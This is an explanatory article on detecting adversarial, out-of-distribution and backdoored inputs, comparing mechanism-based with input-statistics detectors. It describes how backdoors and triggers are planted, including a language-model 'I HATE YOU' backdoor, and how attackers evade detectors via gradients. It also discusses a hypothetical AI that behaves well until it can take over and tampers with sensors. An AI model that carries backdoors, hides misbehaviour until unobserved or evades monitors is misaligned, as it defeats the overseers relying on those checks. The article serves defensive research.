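# Detecting adversarial, out-of-distribution and backdoored inputs: signals from the model's mechanisms compared with signals from input statistics

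## Adversarial, out-of-distribution and backdoored inputs, and how a detector is scored

Anomalous-input detection is the task of flagging inputs for which a trained model's output shouldn't be trusted. Research deals mainly with three kinds of input. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different source than the model's training data. A *backdoored* input contains a trigger, a pattern that sets off behaviour someone planted in the model during training. A detector computes a number from an input and raises an alarm if the number is too high. Some detectors base that number on how rare the input looks or how uncertain the model's output is, while others base it on whether the model produced its output through its usual internal mechanisms.

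### Inside a classifier

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on backdoors, gives the standard description. The image enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers, the layer's *activations*, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for aeroplane, bird and ship become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier outputs "aeroplane". The *loss* measures how badly the output fits a given label. For classifiers it is usually minus the natural logarithm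 of the probability on that label. In this example, the loss is 0.17 if the label is aeroplane and 2.17 if it is bird. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One can just as easily hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten or darken to make the model err.

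### The three kinds of input

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplane, car, bird and truck. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) put clean pictures and all three kinds of anomaly through a single CIFAR-10 classifier, so their set-up is a convenient example. It starts with a photograph of an aeroplane that the classifier labels correctly.

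An attacker makes a picture adversarial by adding a small disturbance to its pixels. The altered picture is x′ = x + δ, where the size of δ stays below a limit ε and the model's answer on x′ differs from its answer on x. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack that follows the pixel gradient towards a chosen wrong label and, after each step, brings any pixel that has exceeded the limit back within it. Their limit was 8/255, which means that no colour value moves by more than 8 of its 255 levels, about 3 per cent. The attack took 100 steps of 1.5/255 each, far more than it needs to reach the edge of the permitted range, so most of the steps search within that range. For a picture of an aeroplane, the target was the next class on the list, "car", although a person would still see an aeroplane in the altered picture.

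The OOD input in the same experiment is an unaltered picture of a house number from SVHN, a dataset of street photographs. The classifier's softmax probabilities always add up to one over its ten classes, with no entry for "none of these", so it labels the house number as a bird, a truck or another of the ten. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines OOD by label, so aeroplane, bird and truck are in-distribution for this classifier, while apple and mountain are OOD. It also sorts OOD data by difficulty. *Near* OOD pictures resemble the training data, as other photographs of single objects do, while *far* OOD pictures, such as digits, textures and house numbers, differ in both subject and low-level statistics. A different dataset can still contain the same classes, and the benchmark's makers had to remove 1,203 pictures from one near-OOD collection because they overlapped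 with CIFAR classes.

Two complications in these definitions affect detectors' scores. First, Zhang and colleagues found labels a poor guide to nearness on ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near OOD is therefore harder partly by definition on ImageNet, whereas on CIFAR-10 this is a finding. Second, definitions differ on whether familiar objects in unfamiliar form are OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right label. In his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD and accepts corrupted pictures as OOD test data. A detector that flags a blurred dog is therefore correct under the broader definition of OOD and raises a false alarm under the narrower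 one.

In the third case a small checkerboard sits in the corner of the aeroplane photograph and the classifier answers "truck", because whoever trained it taught it to. Gu and colleagues describe how this can happen. A user pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test pictures that the supplier has never seen. The supplier adds pictures with the trigger and a false label to the training data, and the model learns the false rule alongside the real task. Ordinary testing misses the rule because the user's test pictures contain no triggers. In one of their experiments a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign served as a trigger for a traffic-sign model, at a cost of less than one per cent of accuracy on clean pictures. Triggers need not be visual, either: Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained language models to reply "I HATE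 YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. (In their picture experiment the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image, and the forced answer was "aeroplane"; the checkerboard comes from their illustration of the idea.)

| | Altered aeroplane (adversarial) | House number (OOD) | Aeroplane with checkerboard (backdoored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it | An attacker, after training | Usually nobody | An attacker, both during training and at the time of use |
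| Has someone tampered with the model? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it look odd to a person? | Hardly | Yes, though near OOD may not | Depends on the trigger |
| Is there a right answer among the ten classes? | Yes | No | Yes |

The row on causes follows NIST (2025), the US standards agency, which classifies attacks by what the attacker must control. An adversarial example requires control over the input at the time of use. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. Gu and colleagues similarly distinguish adversarial examples, which exploit bugs in an honestly trained model, from backdoors, which an attacker inserts deliberately. They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular patterns and treat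 them specially.

The checkerboard is easier to see than many backdoor triggers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) classify the triggers of eleven of the sixteen attacks in *BackdoorBench* as invisible. Some of these warp the picture slightly, and others spread a weak signal across it. A person looking at the inputs would catch most house numbers, some triggers and almost no adversarial examples.

A defender's options besides detection depend on the last row of the table. An altered aeroplane image still has a correct label, and much of the research on adversarial examples tries to train classifiers that give it. A defender can repair a backdoored model, for instance by removing the neurons that respond to the trigger. No label on the list is correct for the house number, so the system can only decline to give one.

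The categories can overlap. For example, an attacker may alter the pixels of a house number so that it gets past an OOD detector. Usage also varies. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of adversarial and OOD inputs, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) describe the trailer in a fatal May 2016 crash as a natural adversarial example. A Tesla's vision system had mistaken the trailer's white side for bright sky. The trailer was not an adversarial example under the definition used above, because nobody had altered it to fool the car.

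### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector assigns each input x an *anomaly score*, s(x), and flags x when s(x) is at or above a *threshold* λ. The score need not be a probability or lie within a fixed range. Some methods produce low raw values for anomalies, in which case s(x) is the negative of the raw value.

To decide what counts as high, a detector needs a reference, called the *trusted set*, which contains examples on which the model is assumed to behave normally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use 2,500 images as the trusted set in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and they define an anomaly as any departure from the model's normal behaviour on that set. The trusted set can also be used to set the threshold, λ. One option they mention is to choose λ so that the detector flags, say, 5 per cent of the trusted examples, or 125 of the 2,500. This controls false alarms only while later normal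 inputs resemble the trusted ones, and it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of anomalies.

At a given threshold, a detector's *true positive rate* is the share of anomalies that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Suppose a detector gives six pictures the following made-up scores.

| Picture | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
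| House number | OOD | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane with checkerboard | Backdoored | 0.7 |
| Ship | Normal | 0.6 |
| Altered aeroplane | Adversarial | 0.4 |
| Bird | Normal | 0.3 |
| Aeroplane | Normal | 0.1 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the three highest-scoring pictures. It catches two of the three anomalies and wrongly flags one of the three normal pictures, the ship, so the true positive rate is 0.67 and the false positive rate is 0.33. Raising the threshold to 0.65 clears the ship and still catches the same two anomalies. Lowering it to 0.35 catches the altered aeroplane too, but still flags the ship. Which of these two settings is better depends on whether a missed anomaly or a false alarm is worse.

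To compare detectors before settling that question, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, describes the area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an anomaly, ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. The table has three anomalies and three normal pictures, which make nine pairs. The house number and the checkerboard each outrank all three normal pictures, and the altered aeroplane outranks two, so eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A detector well below 0.5 does pick up a real difference but ranks the examples in the wrong direction, so reversing its scores would make it better than chance.

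Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be used to compare detectors whose scores are in different units. But a pooled AUROC can hide weaker performance on one kind of anomaly. The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.67 on adversarial examples and 1.0 on each of the other two kinds. The pooled figure averages over all the anomalies in the test, so it depends on how many of each kind the tester included. With eight altered aeroplanes at the same score, one house number and one checkerboard, the same detector would have a pooled AUROC of 0.73. A detector meant to handle all three kinds therefore needs a separate AUROC for each.

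The AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the anomalies. In the six-picture example, that means catching all three anomalies, and the rate is 0.33, which looks much worse than an AUROC of 0.89. Neither figure depends on how common anomalies are in use, and when they are very rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low.

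The rates also depend on which inputs the detector can compare. In *online* detection, it assesses each input on arrival and can compare it only with the trusted set. In *offline* detection, it receives a whole batch and can also compare the inputs with one another. Fifty pictures with the same checkerboard may each look only mildly unusual, but they stand out as a group because the model processes them all in the same peculiar way. Lyons Keenan and colleagues test both settings and attribute part of their offline version's advantage to this effect. They note that the size of the effect depends on how much the anomalies share internal mechanisms. Comparing inputs within a large batch would help little in detecting a single odd picture. Offline detection is suited to auditing past inputs, while a car that must decide whether to brake needs online detection.

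### Why one detector for all three

A deployed classifier can face more than one kind of anomaly. Karunanayake and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where a criminal may disguise a known type of fraud so that the model passes it (an adversarial example) or invent a type that was absent from the model's training data (an OOD input). If the operator downloaded the model from somebody else, it may also contain a backdoor. Karunanayake and colleagues argue for a single defence on the grounds that one mechanism is simpler to build, secure and maintain than several.

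Valdenegro-Toro advises against training a second classifier on known anomalies to detect OOD inputs, unless the operator knows in advance what those inputs will look like. Such a classifier does well on the OOD data it learned from but fails on other OOD data, and there is no limit to how such data can vary. Triggers pose a similar problem, since the attacker picks the pattern and keeps it secret. A detector that learns only what normal inputs look like, from the trusted set, is attractive because it makes no assumption about the anomalies.

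Some of the methods that Karunanayake and colleagues review detect both adversarial and OOD inputs, but with different parameters or thresholds for each, so they are of little help when the type of input isn't known in advance. Relying on a single detector also means that an attacker has only one detector to fool. An attacker who knows how it works can follow the gradient of the anomaly score instead of the loss, adjusting the pixels until the score drops below the threshold.

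The three research fields developed separately, and Karunanayake and colleagues describe most work on adversarial and OOD inputs as proceeding "in silos". Each field has its own benchmark. Adversarial examples have *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used of its type, while OOD detection has OpenOOD and backdoor research has BackdoorBench. A high rank on one leaderboard is therefore no evidence of performance on the other two kinds of input.

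## Deciding what to flag: unusual inputs or unusual reasons for an output

A detector that flags unusual inputs will often disagree with one that flags unusual reasons for an output, because a model can process an ordinary-looking image in an unusual way and a strange-looking image in the usual way.

### The usual reasons for an output

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposes flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.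 The predicted pictures can be identical, so nobody can tell these cases apart from the output alone. Christiano suggests finding out why the model predicts a diamond on examples that are free of tampering, then checking whether that explanation still applies to each new prediction.

In the general version, a function f runs the model on an input and returns a single number that measures some property of the output, such as the logit for "truck". On a training set D, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f], and certain reasons explain that variation. The goal is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same reasons explain for a new input x*.

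A made-up classifier computes its truck logit by adding 4 if the picture shows wheels, 2 if it shows a cargo box and 6 if there is a checkerboard in the corner. In D, 20 per cent of the pictures have wheels, 10 per cent have a cargo box and none has a checkerboard, so the mean logit is 1. An ordinary truck with wheels and a cargo box scores 6, which is 5 above the mean. The wheels account for 3.2 of this rise and the cargo box for 1.8, so the usual reasons explain all of it. An aeroplane with its wheels up and a checkerboard in the corner also scores 6, but the missing wheels and cargo box account for −1 and the checkerboard for +6, so the usual reasons explain none of the rise.

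Real networks don't add up separate reasons this neatly, and Christiano conceded that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation". Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, report that no formal definition of an anomalous mechanism is generally accepted, and they suspect that finding one is the biggest part of the problem. The informal working definition of a *mechanistic anomaly* is an output that the model produces for reasons that do not occur on the trusted set, whether or not the input looks unusual.

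Under this definition, tampering counts as a usual reason if some of the trusted examples contain it. The definition also doesn't require anyone to understand the reasons. A detector only has to flag that an unfamiliar mechanism is active, and people can then investigate it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues contrast this task with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute. They consider that attempt intractable to complete for large models.

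### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Christiano points out that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input from D and normally on an outlier. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, gave an example of a normal response to an outlier in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A model that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any it has seen. If it adds them with the algorithm it learned in training, there is no mechanistic anomaly.

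In one of Christiano's proposed test cases, the input is ordinary but the reason for the output is new. Someone asks a language model whether at least one of two statements is true, and it answers "yes", which may well be correct. On every trusted example, it gave that answer because it treated the first statement as true, but this time it does so because of the second.

The following table applies both criteria to the picture classifier. "Usual-looking" means that a person would see nothing odd.

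| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Usual-looking input | Ordinary photograph; adversarial example, if it works through features that the model also uses on ordinary photographs | Backdoored photograph with a small trigger; adversarial example, if it works through an unusual combination of components |
| Unusual-looking input | Harmless new kind of image, such as an aeroplane in an unfamiliar colour scheme | Far OOD image, such as a house number |

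A detector of unusual inputs flags the bottom row, so it raises a false alarm on the newly painted aeroplane and may miss the small trigger. A detector of unusual mechanisms flags the right-hand column, so it should catch the trigger and let the aeroplane pass. Because both should catch the house number, a high score on far OOD images does not show which criterion a detector uses. The tests that can show this are the small trigger and the newly painted aeroplane.

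Where the house number belongs in the table is an empirical question. A classifier could label it "ship" because of edges that it also uses to recognise ships, in which case the mechanism would be fairly ordinary. Lyons Keenan and colleagues have some evidence against this. They measured how similarly one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier processes each pair of pictures, then drew a map that places similarly processed pictures close together. The house numbers formed their own groups, far from everything else. Backdoored pictures separated clearly from clean pictures of the class that the trigger forces. Adversarial examples stayed within the clusters for the ten classes but formed separate sub-clusters there. The map is a two-dimensional projection for a single classifier, and the technique used to draw it, UMAP, can exaggerate gaps between groups.

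### Whether adversarial examples are mechanistic anomalies

The case for putting adversarial examples in the left-hand column comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as any function g that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the picture is. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·g(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. A *non-robust* feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but a tiny change to the pixels can make it point the wrong way. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice.

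To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture until a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class, so that to a person the whole collection looks mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures. When the wrong classes had been chosen at random, it classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would get ordinary pictures wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the target class in ordinary pictures. A classifier that calls an altered aeroplane a car may be responding to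 patterns that it also responds to in photographs of cars, in which case the reason for its output is a usual one.

Not all adversarial examples are like this. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one classifier while ten others, trained for the same task, still answer correctly. The attacks succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time against the intended classifier and 0.8 per cent against a freshly trained one. Ordinary PGD attacks transferred to the new classifier 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A classifier trained on these pictures classified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 23.7 per cent with PGD, so the alterations contained nothing useful to learn. These attacks seem to exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that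 features were the only cause.

The case for the right-hand column starts from how networks store features. A layer represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this crowding *superposition* and the side effects *interference*. When a layer contains features with strengths aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length one, the reading for feature j is

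aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i.

An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so their overlaps with another feature add little to its reading, and the network can learn to ignore readings below some cut-off. An attacker can exceed the cut-off by raising many features slightly at the same time. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "car" feature by 0.1 and the network ignores readings below 0.4. An ordinary picture that fully activates three of them adds only 0.3 to the car reading. An attack that raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0, and the network detects a car.

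Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this account in small networks where they could calculate the best possible attack from the directions. The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 to the calculated ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. They write that an attacker can activate features "in combinations natural data never produces". Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found the same pattern in networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Clean inputs activated a few features with little interference, while adversarial inputs activated many interfering ones. The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct because nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in them. Stevinson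 and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

The two cases are compatible. Gorton and Lewis read the relabelling experiment as a sign that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, in which each component is familiar but the combination is new. The dispute is then over whether a "reason" is a component or a combination. Combinations are the better choice for a detector because any output of a network, including a backdoored one, comes from neurons that are also active on ordinary inputs, so a definition based on components alone would find few anomalies. If a reason is a combination, an attack that works through interference produces a mechanistic anomaly, but an attack that strengthens one faint pattern typical of real cars does not. A detector that misses some adversarial examples may therefore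 be applying its criterion correctly, even if its operator wanted them caught.

Jenner and colleagues are interested in adversarial examples for a different reason. Much of the research on mechanistic anomalies is concerned with a future model that behaves well throughout training and then turns on its operators once it can succeed. Researchers usually use backdoors as a stand-in, because they too stay hidden until a cue appears. But whoever plants a backdoor trains the model on examples of the bad behaviour, whereas the feared model would misbehave without such training. Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples might be a better stand-in in this respect, since nobody trains a classifier to make those errors either. The difference affects which defences make sense. Further training on trusted data is a decent remedy for a backdoor, but it is pointless against the feared model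 if the trusted data are just the data on which it already behaved well.

A reader of their proposal suggested a version for language models. An automated search can find a string of characters that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. Another participant in the discussion agreed that the reason for this answer seems anomalous, because the answer no longer depends on the question. But if the correct answer is 170, it is hard to tell how much the string influenced the model's answer. Test cases with wrong answers are clearer, though probably also easier to detect.

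### Whether a detector may flag everything new

Detection is easier when the operator accepts an alarm for any input outside the trusted distribution. This is reasonable if the trusted set is broad and the aim is to catch rare, disastrous failures. Detection is harder when some inputs from outside the trusted distribution must pass as normal, because the detector must then distinguish differences that matter from those that don't.

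Xu makes a similar division and is fairly optimistic about the easier version. Suppose a model behaves well on a million trusted examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. Any mechanism that operates much more often than once in a million inputs has probably appeared already, so Xu expects about one false alarm per million inputs, and an operator can reduce that rate by collecting more data. This holds for each mechanism individually, but a model may have many rare ones, so the total false alarm rate depends on how finely the detector distinguishes between mechanisms. Christiano imagines a model with a billion equally important ways of recognising that an object has stayed in place. A million examples could cover at most 0.1 per cent of them, and a detector that flagged every unseen mechanism would raise an alarm on at least 99.9 per cent of normal inputs.

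Filan raised the same difficulty with a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If training ends on day 40, the model is still following the same plan on day 50 that it followed throughout training. Xu answered that a full explanation of its good behaviour must include an internal check, "is it before day 50?", that was always true during training. On day 50 the check is false, so the explanation fails and the detector raises an alarm. Xu acknowledged a drawback of this rule, which is that a model trained before 2024 has also never seen a date in 2024. A detector that treats any change in a previously constant check as an anomaly would flag the start of 2024 as well as the takeover.

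EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the harder version of this problem. It trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set ("Alice-like" names) and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like" names). The trusted examples were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test consisted of hard questions with unfamiliar names of both kinds. A good detector has to flag the answers to prompts with Bob-like names, but not flag an answer merely because its question is harder than the trusted ones.

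### Novel defences and sensor tampering

A more basic objection to the harder version is that there may be no clear line between a harmful anomaly and harmless novelty. Suppose an AI system has always protected the diamond with locks and walls. Then a robber sends in nanobots, and the system builds its own to shoot them down. The diamond is safe and the cameras show it accurately, but it is hard to say that it stayed in the vault for the usual reason. A definition of "usual" loose enough to include this defense might also include tampering with the cameras. With a stricter definition, a detector might flag a case where the robber only brings an unfamiliar drill.

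Christiano accepts a version of this objection. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a detector may flag a clever new defence as readily as tampering. In Filan's interview, Xu says the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be in the vault for any reason. A detector should therefore flag an unusual path from the diamond to the camera, but not an unusual history of how the diamond survived.

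ARC proposes separating them with a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the camera and the plate each report a diamond on half of the training examples. If they were independent, both would report one on a quarter of the examples. But both report one on half, because a real diamond sets off both sensors. The method has four steps.

1. Find an explanation of why the sensors agree on the training set, made up of separate parts.
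2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of training examples with tampering.
3. Consider every reduced explanation that leaves out some parts but still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the agreement in training.
4. Flag a new input if one of these reduced explanations accounts for each sensor's reading separately but not for their agreement.

If a robber has tampered with both sensors, such a reduced explanation exists. It can include the effects of tampering on the camera and the plate but leave out the agreement that tampering produces, because that agreement was too rare in training to be needed. After the nanobot battle, no such explanation exists. Any explanation of the separate readings has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, and to account for the training data it also has to include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors.

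The intuition is that tampering easily fails when part of it is missing. Half-finished tampering leaves one sensor showing a diamond and the other showing none, while a half-finished defence may lose the diamond but leaves the sensors in agreement. One could therefore look for tampering by deleting parts of a plan, predicting the resulting sensor readings and checking whether they contradict each other.

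There are several reasons to doubt that this would work. ARC has no procedure for splitting a large network's behaviour into removable parts, and in 2022 Christiano described the idea as mostly on hold until there was one. It is unclear what the model would predict if a general fact, such as the constancy of gravity, were removed. Each additional part also doubles the number of combinations, so a plan with 30 parts has more than a billion, although a clever search might not need to try them all. A system could avoid contradictions by hiring one person to tamper with everything, since deleting the hiring would remove all the tampering at once. The most awkward case is a robber who also attacks the sensors. An honest system then has to defend each sensor, and deleting half of its defence leaves one sensor corrupted and the other truthful. The test treats such contradictions as signs of tampering,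 so it would flag the honest system.

For now, a detector of unusual mechanisms can at best flag something as new, and a person or another system has to judge whether it is harmful.

### The classification of activation-based methods

Many detectors record a model's activations on trusted examples and flag inputs whose activations lie far from them. Researchers disagree about whether these detectors are mechanistic. Jenner and colleagues count them as mechanistic, noting that many methods for mechanistic anomaly detection can pinpoint which part of the activations was unusual. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, also use the term broadly, to mean using a model's internal features to find anomalies. But EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose work, earlier called detectors that use only activations "non-mechanistic baselines".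 It reserved "mechanistic" for methods based on attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if one internal component were replaced.

The disagreement is partly about whether "mechanistic" in "mechanistic anomaly detection" describes the anomalies or the method of detecting them. It is also substantive, because activations can be unusual without affecting the output. A strange background texture may push some neurons to values they never reach on trusted pictures, while the answer "aeroplane" still depends on the wings. Conversely, a trigger may move the activations only slightly, but in a direction to which the later layers are very sensitive. Lyons Keenan and colleagues classify activation-based detectors separately, as "latent-space" methods, because an attacker can craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while producing normal-looking activations.

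It is clearest to name the task by its goal and the methods by what they measure. Mechanistic anomaly detection is then the task of finding outputs produced for unusual reasons, and any detector can attempt it. An *input-statistics method* scores how improbable the input is or how uncertain the model's output is. An *activation-based method* scores how far the model's internal values are from those on trusted examples. A *mechanism-based method* scores whether the same internal process produced the output as on trusted examples. This last group includes attribution patching and the functional attribution method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which varies the model's weights slightly and checks whether an input's loss rises and falls with the losses of trusted examples.

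## Scoring an input by confidence, density or distance

Most detectors leave the classifier unchanged and compute an anomaly score from numbers it already produces. Confidence and energy use the logits. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance use *features*, the activations of the layer just before the logits. Likelihood requires a second model, trained to estimate how probable an input is.

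Many papers on these scores count normal inputs as the positives, so their "false positive rate at 95 per cent" is the share of OOD inputs that go unflagged when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of normal inputs. *Miss rate* is a clearer name. The false alarm rate at the same threshold is 5 per cent.

### Confidence

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability that the classifier gives to the class it chooses. With the sign reversed, the anomaly score is

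s(x) = −max_c p(c | x).

The table works this out for three inputs to a made-up classifier with three classes.

| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | −8.0 |
| (4, −3, −4) | 0.999 | −4.0 |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.51 | −2.7 |

The exponentials of 8, 1 and 0 are about 2,981, 2.7 and 1, so the top probability is 2,981 divided by 2,984.7, or 0.999. The second input gets the same probability because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and for both inputs the other two logits are 7 and 8 below the top one. A confidence detector therefore can't distinguish these two inputs and flags only the third. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a limit on detection with softmax scores.

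Confidence is a poor guide to adversarial examples because the attack raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. A targeted PGD attack lowers the loss on that label, and at a loss of 0.01 the classifier is 99 per cent confident in it. Stopping as soon as the label changes leaves a less confident error, but the attacker can continue past that point. Backdoors have a similar effect because the classifier learns the false label through the same loss as the true ones, so it learns to be confident when it detects the trigger.

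### Energy

The *energy* of an input is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits fᵢ(x):

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

When one logit is much larger than the others, the energy is close to minus that logit, so it separates the first two inputs in the table, at −8.0 and −4.0. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logarithm of the top probability, which is the confidence score, equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the first input, this is −8.001 + 8 = −0.001, the logarithm of 0.999. Adding the largest logit cancels the overall height of the logits, so confidence does not depend on that height, although energy does.

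In one example from the paper, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test picture and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, using energy instead of confidence lowered the average miss rate from 51.0 to 33.0 per cent. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on house numbers and textures, so the gain depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

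Training generally lowers the energy of training examples by raising their correct logits, as Liu and colleagues argue, but it controls the overall level of the logits only indirectly because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit for an input lowers its energy by 5 and leaves the loss unchanged. An OOD image can therefore have a very large logit, and an attacker can deliberately create one that does.

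Both scores also miss anything in the features that doesn't affect the logits. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix, and some changes to the features cancel out in that multiplication. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of all logit-based scores, although it also found these scores to be the most consistent type across network architectures.

### Likelihood and the likelihood paradox

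A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over whole inputs, and the anomaly score is −log p(x). Some generative models predict a picture one pixel value at a time, and the log probabilities of the values add up to log p(x). A *normalizing flow* uses an invertible function f to turn the picture into a vector that follows a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of the picture is then

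log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the simple distribution and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The second term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. Researchers often report *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more probable picture.

An input's likelihood under a generative model doesn't depend on the classifier. A faint trigger hardly changes this likelihood, whatever it does to the classifier's output. Likelihood can also fail on OOD inputs, for which it had seemed the natural choice. In 2018, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, reported results for a flow-based generative model trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while pictures of house numbers, which were not in the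 training data, averaged 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, and each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the model gave house numbers the higher likelihood by about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures the higher likelihood. Whether high or low likelihood indicates an anomaly therefore depends on which anomalies turn up.

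Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the stretching term was the cause, but the result persisted in a flow where that term is the same for every input. A later explanation relies on the fact that a region's probability is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with very high density can contain almost no probability. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. Suppose one is a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third, and the other is a distant needle, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two. Even if 99 per cent of samples come from the sheet and 1 per cent from the needle, the density is about ten times as high at the needle's centre as at the sheet's.

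Images of house numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they can occupy a region with high density but very little total probability. This would explain why a model trained on the photographs can give house numbers a high likelihood yet never generate one. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input as normal only if its likelihood is high and the density around it extends in many directions. Their detector performed as well as or better than the best other detectors using the same generative models.

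Another proposal is to flag inputs whose density is atypically low or high. Whether an input counts as typical depends on which property the designer checks. For example, in a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. A detector that checks distance from the origin would therefore flag the origin, but one that checks the average of the coordinates would not, because that average is close to zero for ordinary samples too.

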